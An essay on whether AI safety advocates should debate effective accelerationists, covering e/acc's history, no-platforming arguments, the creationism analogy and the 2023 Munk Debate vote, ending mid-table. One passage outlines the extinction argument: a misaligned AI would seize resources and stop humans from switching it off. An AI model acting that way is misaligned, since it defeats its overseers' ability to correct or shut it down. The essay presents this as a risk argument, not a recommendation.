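# Whether AI safety advocates should publicly debate accelerationists

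## Who the two sides are and what they disagree about

AI safety advocates argue publicly that advanced AI poses grave risks, including human extinction, and call for precautions or a slowdown. Accelerationists argue for faster AI development. The most visible belong to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and holds that people should develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. The two sides argue daily on social media and occasionally on stage. Safety advocates disagree among themselves about whether to take part in these arguments.

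### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 two anonymous Twitter users, "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord", hosted a late-night conversation about technological progress on Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms. The Free Press reported in December 2023 that their early sessions drew fewer than ten people and later ones up to 10,000. Also in May 2022, the Jezos account announced the movement, effective accelerationism, in a tweet that its owner has since admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts the dangers of AI among its main causes.

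Guillaume Verdon, the Canadian physicist behind the Jezos account, worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a start-up developing a new kind of chip for AI. Few people knew he ran the account until Forbes identified him in December 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says that reporters matched his voice in old talks to Jezos's voice in audio rooms, went through company filings and his private Facebook account, and contacted his investors, after which he confirmed his identity. He had wanted a pseudonym so that people would judge his ideas apart from his job and record. Exposure did him no obvious harm, and he soon announced $14.1 million of seed funding for Extropic. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the Jezos account a "patron saint of techno-optimism",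 while detractors called it "absolutely toxic for the AI discourse".

E/acc's main claim is that physical law favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and use it to grow, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are all products of this tendency. Its supporters conclude that people should speed the process up and trust markets rather than governments to steer it.

Verdon and Bayeslord set out the reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that serves as the movement's manifesto. They start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and disperse more of it. Things that copy themselves disperse more energy than things that do not, so the theory is supposed to explain replication and, with it, evolution. They then describe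 intelligence as a faster way of finding resources, firms and states as larger organisms made of many intelligent agents, and capitalism as the mechanism that moves resources to those that make good use of them.

Accelerationists also borrow from the biologist Ronald Fisher in their case against regulation. His theorem links the rate at which a population's average fitness rises to the variance in fitness within it. By analogy, they argue, a society with many competing experiments adapts faster than one whose regulators have narrowed the options. They add that regulators work from crude models of a system too chaotic to predict. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics, treats the thermodynamic principle as the core of the movement and notes that the idea has proved "somewhat memetically sticky".

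Even if the physics is correct, it doesn't follow that people ought to do what the universe favours. One reader illustrated this in a comment under the manifesto with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because her death would return useful nutrients to the ecosystem.

AI safety advocates object most to a passage about what should survive. *Notes* declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and Verdon counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, who expect that consciousness must move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. Read alone, that sounds like indifference to whether humans survive. Verdon took a milder position in his interview with Fridman, so critics of the manifesto and critics of the interview would be arguing against rather different views. He told Fridman that the most likely future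 was one in which people augment themselves with AI, while other AI systems, unconnected to anything biological, exist alongside them. Both founders have also said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, as long as fear does not become the main guide to what gets built.

### AI safety advocates

The argument that AI could cause human extinction is older than e/acc. Several companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at nearly every task, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intended. A system with some other goal would have reason to gather resources and keep people from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. If it were far more capable than the people opposing it, it would probably succeed. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who donates to AI safety work, told The Free Press,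 "Whatever goal it has, if it's much smarter than you, it will beat you." When the reporter asked how, he suggested self-copying nanobots or a virus that takes over every computer, but he thinks that guessing the method misses the point.

For years this was the concern of a small research field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to the subject in 2005, and much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum. According to The New Atlantis, technologists tolerated and sometimes funded the work but didn't engage with it much until ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave the field a public role.

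AI safety advocates disagree about what should be done, as two documents from 2023 show. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause development of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. More than a thousand people initially signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a statement that warned of extinction but did not call for a pause. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, and their companies continued to develop AI. People who share the worry may therefore want a halt or a licensing law, or may only want a careful company to lead. They also disagree about tactics,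 including street protest, quiet lobbying, research inside the laboratories and debating accelerationists.

### Where the two sides part

In his interview with Verdon, Fridman raised the safety camp's proposals one by one. The proposals, from a 2023 paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, were access for independent auditors, a third of AI research budgets for safety, mandatory safety measures when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon already favoured liability. He expected auditors to appear without any law, because customers would want proof that a product works, and he called the fixed share of the budget arbitrary. He did not address the measures for dangerous capabilities. He objected most strongly to closeness between government and the largest AI companies, which he thought could lead to a state-backed cartel with "absolute power over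 the people".

Both sides say they want reliable AI, but they disagree about what will produce it. Verdon expects it to come from market selection. Customers drop products that fail, firms pay for the damage, and over time the market produces useful AI systems, much as people bred dogs from wolves. This requires failures that customers and firms can survive and learn from, and AI safety advocates are worried about a failure that would leave no customers to learn from it.

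Some people on both sides see AI development as an evolutionary process but disagree about where it leads. Fridman cited Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and argues that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans. Verdon replied that humans do the selecting at present, and that he saw no clear reason why AI alone would win out over humans and AI together.

They also disagree about whether anyone can quantify the danger. Verdon refuses to give a probability of doom because he thinks civilisation is too chaotic to forecast, evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening outcomes, and anyone who could estimate such things well would be rich from trading shares. He still makes one forecast, that the laws of physics make a larger and better civilisation more likely. An AI safety advocate can fairly ask how he can predict that if civilisation is too chaotic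 to forecast.

### Accelerationists outside e/acc

Many people who want faster AI development have no interest in thermodynamics. Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, arguing that more technology can solve any material problem. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes the manifesto as formalizing a position that had already caught on among technology executives and anonymous posters. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is the movement's insult for anyone who wants to slow down. As the headline suggests, accelerationism had become part of presidential politics as well as memes by the time the article appeared.

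Some people adopted the e/acc label without its doctrine. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, objected when writers in an older, more radical accelerationist tradition criticised e/acc. In a reply quoted in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post from that tradition, he said that technological optimism was the core of e/acc, that the movement was nonpartisan and that he was a moderate Democrat. Augustus Doricko, whose company seeds clouds to bring rain to farmland, described e/acc to The Free Press as a revolt against his generation's apocalyptic mood. Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, connected it with a campaign for more housing and police in San Francisco. Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, described hundreds of mostly young, mostly male AI enthusiasts dancing beneath a banner with a call to accelerate at a nightclub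 party in that city in November 2023, though it is unclear how many of them had read *Notes*.

The boundary is even less clear inside the AI laboratories. The Free Press called Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the movement's "poster boy" while noting that he does not use the label. It also reported one unnamed source's claim that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to quit during OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 were of the e/acc mindset, but staff had other reasons to want their chief executive back. Leaders of OpenAI had also signed the extinction statement six months earlier, so the same person can be counted in both camps, depending on who is classifying them.

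Officials are another group. Some want AI developed quickly for economic growth or to compete with China, but would not call themselves e/acc. Others have rejected the movement by name. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, told a defence conference that the country could not embrace effective acceleration with AI.

Much of the disagreement over whether to debate accelerationists depends on which accelerationists a speaker has in mind. Advising against debating a pseudonymous account that posts insults is different from advising against debating an investor with influence in Washington or an engineer at an AI lab.

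### What counts as debating

The word covers at least five activities, which differ in who controls the exchange and who hears it.

- Replies on X, as Twitter now calls itself. They are short and public, and anyone can join in. When the Jezos account announced e/acc, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru responded by calling its members "absolutely bonkers"; nobody owed her an answer.
- Written rebuttals, in which an author quotes a claim and examines it at length, as *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* does with e/acc's physics. The opponent need not agree to take part and cannot interrupt.
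- Podcast conversations. Here a host sets the pace and often supplies the objections, as Fridman did with Hendrycks's argument. Open audio rooms are a looser version. In one of them the musician Grimes warned e/acc's founders that their style was frightening people into lobbying for regulation.
- Moderated debates, with two sides, a subject agreed in advance and a third person who can hold the speakers to it.
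- Debates with an audience vote. Organisers poll the listeners before and after, so that this form, unlike the rest, comes with some measure of whether anyone moved.

An advocate can accept some of these and refuse others. One might write a long rebuttal of *Notes* but decline to share a stage with Verdon for fear of legitimation, meaning that agreeing to debate someone signals that their position deserves a serious hearing. Another might never reply to an accelerationist on X, because each reply can bring the original post to new readers, but gladly accept a moderated debate with a vote. Others care more about who the opponent is than about the format.

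The question is when an AI safety advocate does better to debate an accelerationist in public than to decline, given the opponent, the format and the audience. Much depends on whether a debate moves listeners who have not yet taken a side or merely entertains those who have. The evidence comes from a handful of events and a little experimental work on answering science denial. The Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 included an audience vote. George Hotz, a programmer and entrepreneur, debated Yudkowsky that August, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, debated Verdon in early 2024. Shapira has argued with accelerationists since 2023, and since 2024 has done so on his own online show, Doom Debates. In May 2026 Yudkowsky took part in a paid debate with an anonymous opponent. For comparison, there are also debates with policy experts, and cooperative formats in which the two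 sides look together for the crux (a point that would change a debater's conclusion if they changed their mind about it).

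## The argument for ignoring e/acc and the replies to it

Within months of e/acc's launch, AI safety advocates were disagreeing about whether to answer it. They argued mostly on forums where effective altruists and AI safety researchers talk among themselves, in posts of a few sentences each.

### The advice to stop replying

When a member of one forum asked for serious critiques of e/acc of moderate length, one person replied instead that effective altruists already spent too much time engaging with e/acc online and should mostly ignore it. This person argued that e/acc's arguments were unusually bad, that its supporters seemed unusually prone to motivated reasoning (arguing towards a conclusion they already wanted), and that the group was neither powerful nor persuasive. The person still thought it was important to engage with some accelerationists.

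Some of these grounds support the advice much better than others. A bad argument is well worth answering if it convinces thousands of people, and it should be easier to answer than a good one. Motivated reasoning is a reason to expect that Verdon will concede nothing on stage, but that matters less to a debater who wants to reach uncommitted listeners, since they can notice a weak reply whether or not he admits to it. The advice therefore depends mostly on the claim that e/acc had little influence, which could quickly stop being true.

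Another member replied that they had also leaned towards ignoring e/acc, but that it had recently had some success, and the chief executive of Notion and the president of Y Combinator by then identified with it. Refusing to engage might slow the movement's growth, the member wrote, but it might also let e/acc win over people whom a strong counter-argument would have dissuaded.

The two executives who joined e/acc are good evidence against the claim that it was powerless, but weaker evidence that they joined because safety advocates stayed silent. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's president, saw e/acc as technological optimism, so rebutting the movement's claims about thermodynamics would probably not have addressed his reasons for joining. To keep him out, an advocate would have had to argue with him about growth and regulation.

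The exception for other accelerationists is also hard to apply. One participant thought that e/acc had achieved little outside its corner of Twitter, but noticed that its arguments resembled those of Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who rejects the extinction argument. In a Canadian parliamentary hearing published on openparliament.ca, a member also linked them, asking a witness for a yes or no on effective accelerationism and attributing the "mantra" to those two men. If the famous accelerationists and the anonymous ones make the same claim about regulation, an advocate who answers one has answered the others, and it makes sense to choose the opponent with the larger undecided following.

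### Whether to argue on X

In 2022 a forum member posted screenshots of tweets attacking AI safety. Many were poorly reasoned and some were just insults, but the poster believed they circulated widely among researchers working to make AI more capable. The poster asked whether the AI safety field could improve its image.

Several readers doubted there was a problem. One found the tweets mild by Twitter's standards, and another expected anyone could find similar tweets about Mother Teresa. A reader who suspected e/acc was a few people posing as a crowd had been trying not to publicise it. Someone else advised blocking such accounts freely, because people who take a grand public stand often end up as useful foils for the other side.

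The poster answered that engagement was worth doing only if it lowered the risk from AI. But some of the critics had influence, and public opinion was a strategic asset for anyone who wanted the major laboratories to adopt safety proposals. Judging engagement by its effect on risk is sensible, but it requires knowing who reads the tweets, and nobody in the thread knew. One reader asked for evidence that a particular critic had any following outside the community. Another thought a typical machine-learning researcher would see hardly any of the tweets.

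A later dispute was about how X affects its users. One forum member recommended that nobody in the community engage there, arguing that the platform uses rapid feedback to train people to seek approval. The member also argued that regular readers start to think in the style of the posts, which are short, vague, reactive and preoccupied with status, and that AI alignment researchers would have the most to lose because their work requires clear thinking.

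Others replied that few forum readers were alignment researchers, that many were already on X, and that posting there gave ordinary members a rare way to contribute. One thought people would be fine if they wrote at length, kept X from becoming their main social life, and stayed reasonable while their opponents were nasty. The objector was mostly unpersuaded, because the worry was about habits of thought rather than lost time. But when someone suggested writing offline and using X only to distribute the result, the objector agreed that this was less bad because it avoids the rapid back-and-forth.

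That concession matters for debates because, if the damage comes from the speed of the exchange, advocates have a reason to avoid quarrels in the replies but no particular reason to avoid a moderated debate with weeks of preparation. Nobody in the dispute offered measurements of the damage, but the advice to write slowly and post rarely has so little downside that an advocate could follow it without waiting for them.

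Another worry is that conflict helps e/acc, because a movement forms more easily when it has an enemy. One writer on the forums pointed to e/acc flags that adapt the slogan "come and take it" to AI chips, and to principled libertarians who moved towards e/acc because they shared its opposition to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. But proposals to regulate AI provoked those reactions. Advocates who want regulation will keep proposing it, so e/acc would still have an enemy if they refused to debate.

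### The legitimation argument

The forum posts leave out most of the steps between "e/acc is unserious" and "don't debate it". The full argument from legitimation is as follows.

1. When a respected person agrees to debate someone, the uncommitted audience takes this as a sign that the opponent's position deserves a serious hearing.
2. The sign gives e/acc standing that it does not already have.
3. Defeating e/acc in the debate does not take this standing away again.
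4. E/acc's position does not deserve the standing.
5. The extra standing does more harm than the debate does good.

If all five premises are true, advocates should decline. Three are empirical: whether audiences read an acceptance in this way, whether e/acc has standing to gain, and whether a good rebuttal cancels the gain. A researcher could test each by showing some people a debate and others either a rebuttal without an opponent or nothing. Whether e/acc deserves a hearing is a judgement about its arguments. Whether the harm outweighs the good is partly empirical, but it also depends on how an advocate weighs making e/acc slightly more respectable against persuading some number of listeners.

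The philosopher Neil Levy explains how such a sign might work in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019). No-platforming is the practice of preventing people from speaking at a venue because of their views. Levy distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether a claim is true, from higher-order evidence, which bears on how someone came to believe it and therefore on how far to trust the belief. In his example, two friends split a restaurant bill and arrive at £34 and £36. Both have seen the same prices, but if they are about equally good at arithmetic, the disagreement alone should make each of them less confident.

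Levy argues that an invitation to speak is higher-order evidence in favour of the speaker, because being chosen over other possible speakers suggests competence and sincerity. The evidence is stronger when the venue is more selective and prestigious. A TED talk confers a good deal of credibility, while a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner confers none, because speakers there choose themselves.

Levy then explains why a rebuttal does not undo the effect. Suppose a university invites a climate-change sceptic, and an audience member refutes the talk. The audience learns that the sceptic's claims are false, but the invitation is still evidence that the university thought the sceptic worth inviting. Only a fact about the invitation, such as a large donation from the speaker or a family tie to the dean, would undercut that evidence. In the journal version of the argument, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order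 Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (2019), Levy calls this a "powerful consideration" in favour of refusing some speakers a platform.

His account needs adjusting for AI safety advocates, who are usually guests of a podcast or debate organiser that chooses the speakers. By agreeing to appear, the advocate adds some credibility to what the host has already given the opponent, and how much depends on how well known the opponent is. Verdon was already well known by the end of 2023, so one more person willing to talk to him could not have added much. An anonymous account with a few hundred followers is closer to Levy's man on the soapbox, and a reply from a well-known researcher might be the only sign of credibility it ever gets. The risk of legitimising an opponent is therefore a better reason to ignore obscure accelerationists than famous ones.

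An advocate can also weaken the signal by giving the audience a reason for the debate other than the quality of the opponent's ideas, such as by saying at the start, "I am here because officials and investors listen to this man." Levy does not discuss this move, but it follows from his view that an audience discounts an invitation once it learns an unflattering reason for it.

### Refusal sends a signal too

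Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, object that Levy counts the misleading evidence an invitation creates but not the misleading evidence a refusal creates. When a university excludes dissenters, its members meet fewer real objections and get less practice at defending their assumptions. Outsiders who notice this have some reason to trust the university less, even on questions where it is right. The excluded speakers can also present themselves as victims of censorship, which increases distrust among people who already suspect academics of political bias. Peters and Nottelmann conclude that there are good reasons on both sides and that nobody has weighed them properly, not that universities should invite everyone.

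Levy had already accepted part of this in the comments under his essay. He agreed that people can cite their own exclusion as evidence in their favour. He also thought that whether including or excluding them gives them more legitimacy was partly an empirical question, and that the answer "might differ from issue to issue".

Declining a debate is much milder than keeping someone off a stage. In a later chapter, *Refusing debate*, Levy distinguishes people who will not disagree publicly on a question from those who also try to prevent others from doing so. An advocate who turns down an invitation leaves Verdon free to speak, so the objections about censorship mostly do not apply. The objection about untested beliefs still applies. AI safety advocates spent years discussing their ideas on their own forums, and a listener who hears that they will not face critics could reasonably wonder how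 well those ideas would hold up elsewhere.

Peters and Nottelmann make an exception for speakers who try to win by rhetoric or manipulation instead of coherent argument, and consider it hardly controversial to exclude them. Whether an accelerationist falls under the exception depends on the person and the occasion. Many of the Jezos account's posts are provocation, but its owner spent hours answering objections with Fridman, so an advocate could consistently ignore the account and still agree to debate him.

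### What biologists did about creationists

People who advise against debating accelerationists often cite the biologists who refuse to share a stage with creationists. That dispute is much older than e/acc, and there is a better record of how both sides behaved.

Finkelman (2008), in the book review *Kim Sterelny's Dawkins vs. Gould*, describes how Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould agreed in 2001 not to debate Phillip Johnson, the law professor who founded the intelligent design movement. Johnson had announced that he would debate Darwinists only if they put a "significant figure at risk", meaning Dawkins, Gould or someone of similar stature. Finkelman explains that the debate itself would have been a coup for Johnson, since people would assume that scientists of that rank took up only serious challenges. Dawkins and Gould disagreed about much of evolutionary theory, and in a draft letter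 for both to sign, Dawkins wrote that they would get on with their own work and occasionally with the more worthwhile task of debating each other.

Dawkins has given the same reason many times. In a 2013 interview reported in The Christian Post's *Richard Dawkins Explains Why He Doesn't Debate Young Earth Creationists* (2013), he credited Gould with the point that creationists win as soon as a scientist agrees to appear, because they want "the oxygen of respectability". Others refused for more practical reasons. In *Desperate the Discovery Institute begs my readers to ask me to debate* (2013), the evolution blog Why Evolution Is True turned down the Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting intelligent design, because it thought a debate would only bring the institute traffic.

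Levy thinks the biologists had a point. He writes that creationists have sought out famous scientists so that they could say they had debated them, and that a creationist can win such a debate because winning depends as much on presentation as on substance. E/acc is similar to creationism in that both movements want attention, have entertaining speakers, and draw large conclusions from a contested reading of some science.

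The differences matter more, and the biggest is how much experts agree. Biologists overwhelmingly accept evolution, so a stage with one biologist and one creationist gives a false picture of the field. AI researchers have no comparable consensus on extinction risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of it, while LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks they are wrong. A debate on the subject therefore shows the audience a real disagreement among experts.

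This also weakens Levy's argument, which applies to views that "we know to be false". E/acc's step from physics to what people ought to do may qualify, but the claims that AI will probably not escape human control and that regulation would entrench a few large companies are unsettled. Peters and Nottelmann cite experiments in which people judged arguments on politically charged questions by whether they liked the conclusion. They infer that the people most eager to exclude a view are poorly placed to say how bad it is. This applies to both sides here, and an advocate who finds all accelerationist arguments unusually weak should consider whether dislike of the conclusions is affecting that judgment.

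However, an open question doesn't automatically call for debate. *Not Up for Debate*, a paper on no-platforming and what it calls tipping issues, argues that there are reasons to refuse a platform even when a question is open, and reasons to grant one when it is closed. Because there is no consensus on AI risk, safety advocates lack the biologists' best reason for refusing to debate, but they may still have others, such as an opponent's habits or a bad format.

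The cases also differ in the debaters' standing. Dawkins would have had nearly all the scientific prestige in a debate with Johnson. An AI safety advocate who debates Andreessen may be the lesser-known of the two and may gain more respectability from the debate than he does. Before ChatGPT, advocates wanted such debates and did not get them.

The biologists' rule also allows debate with some people they think are wrong. *Exposing Richard Dawkins' Fearful Statement on William Craig* (2019), a post on James Bishop's blog, quotes Dawkins as saying that he would happily debate a bishop, a cardinal or a pope, but not creationists or people whose only claim to fame is debating. Under a similar rule, an AI safety advocate would debate LeCun, Andreessen and probably Verdon, who has worked in physics and runs a chip company, but not accounts known only for their posts. This is close to the forum member's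 advice to ignore e/acc but engage other accelerationists, except that it would probably allow a debate with Verdon.

### Yudkowsky's student in jeans

Eliezer Yudkowsky took a side in the creationism dispute long before e/acc existed. In 2009 Bloggingheads.tv, which published video conversations between pairs of thinkers, featured a young-earth creationist and then Michael Behe, a leading proponent of intelligent design. The physicist Sean Carroll and the science writer Carl Zimmer stopped appearing on the site in protest. Yudkowsky (2009) said in *Why I'm Staying On Bloggingheads.tv* that he would not join them.

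In the discussion below his LessWrong post, he called it terrible that the site had paired Behe with someone who did not oppose him, but he accepted that it was an honest mistake. He disliked the idea of never giving creationists space to debate, because they already had plenty of airtime and listeners. If scientists feared lending them prestige, he suggested sending a bright student in jeans instead, so that creationists would get an answer but no famous opponent to boast about. An experienced critic of creationism would first vet the student for debating skill and scientific accuracy.

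One reader thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the average student, and he replied that he did not mean an average one. Another pointed out that the site's reputation was also at stake. Scientists would still leave a venue that treated creationism as a question on which reasonable people differ, whoever did the debating. Levy makes the same point about venues, and having a student debate does not solve the problem.

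The economist Robin Hanson objected to boycotts altogether. He wrote that people lose something if the advocates of a view with a 10 per cent chance of being right cannot make their best case. Wei Dai, another contributor, answered that physics journals do not give every crank a voice. Status is part of how society rewards scientists for useful work, so scientists may reasonably protect it, even if they sometimes miss a good idea as a result. Hanson's argument fits accelerationism better than creationism, whose chance of being right is far below 10 per cent. Many people who warn about extinction think it less likely than not, so they accept that the accelerationists' most important prediction may come true.

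Yudkowsky's suggestion also applies to AI. An organisation worried about legitimising e/acc could send a capable but little-known speaker instead of its best-known researcher. However, famous speakers draw undecided listeners, and without them a debate may reach only people who already follow both camps.

### The argument for debating

The opposing argument also has several steps.

1. Some people who encounter e/acc have not made up their minds, and a debate would reach them.
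2. They will encounter its claims whether or not AI safety advocates answer.
3. If nobody answers, some of them will conclude that no answer exists, or that advocates are afraid or contemptuous.
4. A live opponent can expose weak reasoning that would pass unnoticed in a speech or a post.
5. The exchange can reveal cruxes.
6. Together these gains outweigh any standing that e/acc acquires.

The argument for ignoring e/acc and the replies to it rest almost entirely on empirical claims, some of which could be true while others are false. For example, a debate could expose bad reasoning to an audience that had already made up its mind, or it could reach thousands of undecided people without changing their views.

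Defenders of debate in the creationism dispute mostly argued that it reaches people who would otherwise not hear the case for evolution. When Bill Nye, an American science presenter, agreed to debate the creationist Ken Ham in 2014, Skeptic Ink's *Ignoring Ridiculous Beliefs* (2014) argued that many people who reject evolution were home-schooled and never had a class that taught it, so somebody had to go to them. Euan Nisbet, a scientist at Royal Holloway, University of London, wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that students do listen and can change their minds. But he was describing his own teaching, where, unlike a debater, he has weeks with the same students and sets the order of topics.

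Critics of Nye made the usual complaint that debating gives the other side a platform. Reason's *How Really to Debate Creationists*, published the day after the debate, notes that The Daily Beast and Slate had scolded him for it, and concedes that a demagogue can be entertaining much more easily than a careful scientist can. Other sceptics argue with creationists in writing, partly to sharpen their own understanding, but consider open-ended public debates a losing proposition because the opponent can raise new points faster than anyone can answer them. A debater can reduce that problem by insisting on a narrow topic before accepting.

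There is plenty of evidence that opponents will call a refusal cowardice. After Dawkins declined on a radio show to debate Stephen Meyer, an advocate of intelligent design, Meyer's website ran the story under the headline *Dawkins Dodges Meyer, Won't Debate Evolution vs. Design* (2009). Bishop's blog called Dawkins's refusal to debate the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig "fearful". But these are opponents' outlets, which would surely have celebrated an acceptance too, and they do not show what undecided readers made of the refusals.

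Effective altruists had a similar argument about an academic who had become a harsh public critic of their movement. Some thought it was wise to ignore attacks because conflict attracts clicks. Others believed that years of silence had let the criticism spread into universities and magazines, and that people had taken the silence as an admission of guilt or as contempt. One proposed calm, factual and rather boring replies to show bystanders that the story had another side, with no hope of converting the critic. Nobody could say whether earlier replies would have changed anything. The advice still applies to debates with accelerationists, where the effect on bystanders also matters.

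One example of debate exposing weak reasoning comes from a forum member who had listened to Verdon's audio rooms. The member reported that when people raised the standard objection, that a tendency of the universe is not necessarily good, e/acc supporters replied that fighting the universe was pointless because anyone who tried would lose. That reply changes the subject from what people should want to what they can prevent. Readers of the manifesto would never see this change, since it appears only under questioning. The account comes from a critic, but anyone can check it by raising the same objection with an e/acc supporter in public.

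Advocates could try to get the same benefit by having a colleague play the accelerationist, but Peters and Nottelmann cite an experiment that suggests this would work less well. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had 47 people discuss, in groups, how much compensation an accident victim should receive. In each group, a confederate argued for an unusually high sum from the same script. Some groups thought the dissenter was sincere, and others knew he or she was playing devil's advocate. People who faced the apparently sincere dissenter afterwards listed more thoughts on both sides of the question. The study is small, and it measured participants' thoughts, not an audience's opinions. Still, it gives some reason to think that listeners would think harder about a real accelerationist's arguments than about the same arguments from a stand-in.

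Finding cruxes may be the benefit of debate that advocates undervalue most, because it helps them even if nobody in the audience changes their mind. *What is up with e/acc*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an attempt to state the view of the movement's right-leaning wing in its strongest form. These supporters think AI is unlikely to go rogue and cause a catastrophe, and that their political opponents are much more likely to capture the AI industry through regulation. They would therefore consider it good for humanity to double the chance of rogue AI if that halved the chance of capture.

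The deal doubles the chance of a catastrophe from rogue AI, *p*, and halves the chance of political capture, *q*. If the catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as capture, expected harm is proportional to *kp* + *q* before the deal and 2*kp* + *q*/2 after it, so the deal reduces expected harm only if *kp* is less than *q*/2. Someone who puts *p* at 1 per cent and *q* at 40 per cent should accept it if the catastrophe would be less than twenty times as bad as capture. If *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is unchanged, the catastrophe has to be less than twice as bad. Someone who counts extinction as hundreds of times worse than capture should refuse in both cases.

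An advocate who knows this can ask the accelerationist for *p* and *k* instead of defending caution in general. The question is awkward for Verdon, who refuses to give a probability of doom and so cannot show that such a trade would be worth making. It is also awkward for some advocates, who would have to say how likely they think political capture is and how bad they think it would be.

Advocates can answer e/acc in writing instead of debating. A long rebuttal addresses claims that would otherwise go unanswered, and it gives the opponent less prominence than a shared stage does. But it mostly reaches people willing to read at length, and its author has to guess how the opponent would reply. A critic who answered only *Notes* would have missed the milder position Verdon took when talking to Fridman. In a debate, an advocate could have asked him which position he held.

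## The Munk Debate and experiments on answering science denial

The arguments for debating and for declining both rest on guesses about what listeners do afterwards. In June 2023 a Toronto audience voted before and after a debate on whether AI threatens human existence. In 2019 two psychologists published experiments on what happens when somebody does or doesn't answer a person who denies established science. The debate had no control group, and the experiments, which did, were about vaccines and climate change rather than AI.

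### The debate in Toronto

Munk Debates, a Canadian charity, asks its audiences to vote on a motion twice, and the side that gains votes wins. On 22 June 2023 the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter three months earlier. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes the event at Roy Thomson Hall as sold out. Shared Hallucination, a podcast with AI-generated voices, puts the audience at about 3,000, a figure best treated as a rough guess.

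The fullest account of the Munk Debate is Karl von Wendt's LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Von Wendt calls himself heavily biased towards the motion, but he thought the moderator was fair and the structure good. Each speaker had six minutes to open and then a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

Tegmark says he put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent and asked the audience to be humble about what AI might do. Bengio said he had long thought superhuman AI was far off but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. LeCun agreed that superhuman AI would come, but he thought the risk was about as small as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. He argued that engineers would make AI systems docile, that nobody would build an unsafe one, that well-meaning people would have better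 AI than malicious people, and that too much caution would stifle innovation. Mitchell did not expect superhuman AI in the foreseeable future. She called the fear of extinction ungrounded speculation that distracts from the harm AI already does.

LeCun and Mitchell therefore contradicted each other on whether superhuman AI is coming at all. Von Wendt suspects that this helped them, because LeCun looked like the moderate next to Mitchell, who dismissed the risk entirely, and unsure listeners may have sided with LeCun. Von Wendt calls this highly speculative, and the vote cannot test it because the audience voted on the motion, not on the speakers.

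One of his readers pointed to an answer the safety side had missed. Mitchell argued that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to know what people really want. Bengio or Tegmark could have replied that the machine might know and not care. Defenders of debate hope a live exchange will expose gaps like this, but here a reader noticed it afterwards. Other readers disagreed about who had argued well. One thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had leaned on authority, but still moved slightly towards Bengio's view.

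### The result and its corrections

Before the debate, 67 per cent of voters supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. Ninety-two per cent said they might change their minds, which the moderator thought might be a record for the series.

The voting system apparently broke down in the hall during the second vote, so the organisers collected votes by email. A recording of the debate ends with 61 per cent for the motion and 39 per cent against, but the organisers later published a tally of 64 to 36, which a reader copied into the discussion below von Wendt's post. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, while the technology blog Global Nerdy reported a gain of four points the week after the debate. The two figures are probably the same result with different rounding. For example, a fall in support from 67.4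 to 63.6 per cent is 3.8 points, which rounds to four, but the rounded percentages, 67 and 64, are three points apart.

Munk Debates has had to correct a result before. After Steve Bannon debated David Frum on populism in 2018, the organisers announced that Bannon had swayed the audience. The next day they blamed a technical error and said that opinion had not shifted. The correction to the AI debate was smaller and left the winner unchanged, but it cut the margin from six points to three.

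### Reading a three-point shift

In a notice linking to a news article, Munk Debates (2023) said that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. But the votes show only the net change, which is the number of people who stopped supporting the motion minus the number who started supporting it. Large movements in opposite directions can cancel out.

Suppose 1,000 people voted both times, 670 of them for the motion at the start. All of the following are consistent with 640 votes for it at the end:

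| What happened | Left the motion | Joined the motion | Changed their minds | Final votes for |
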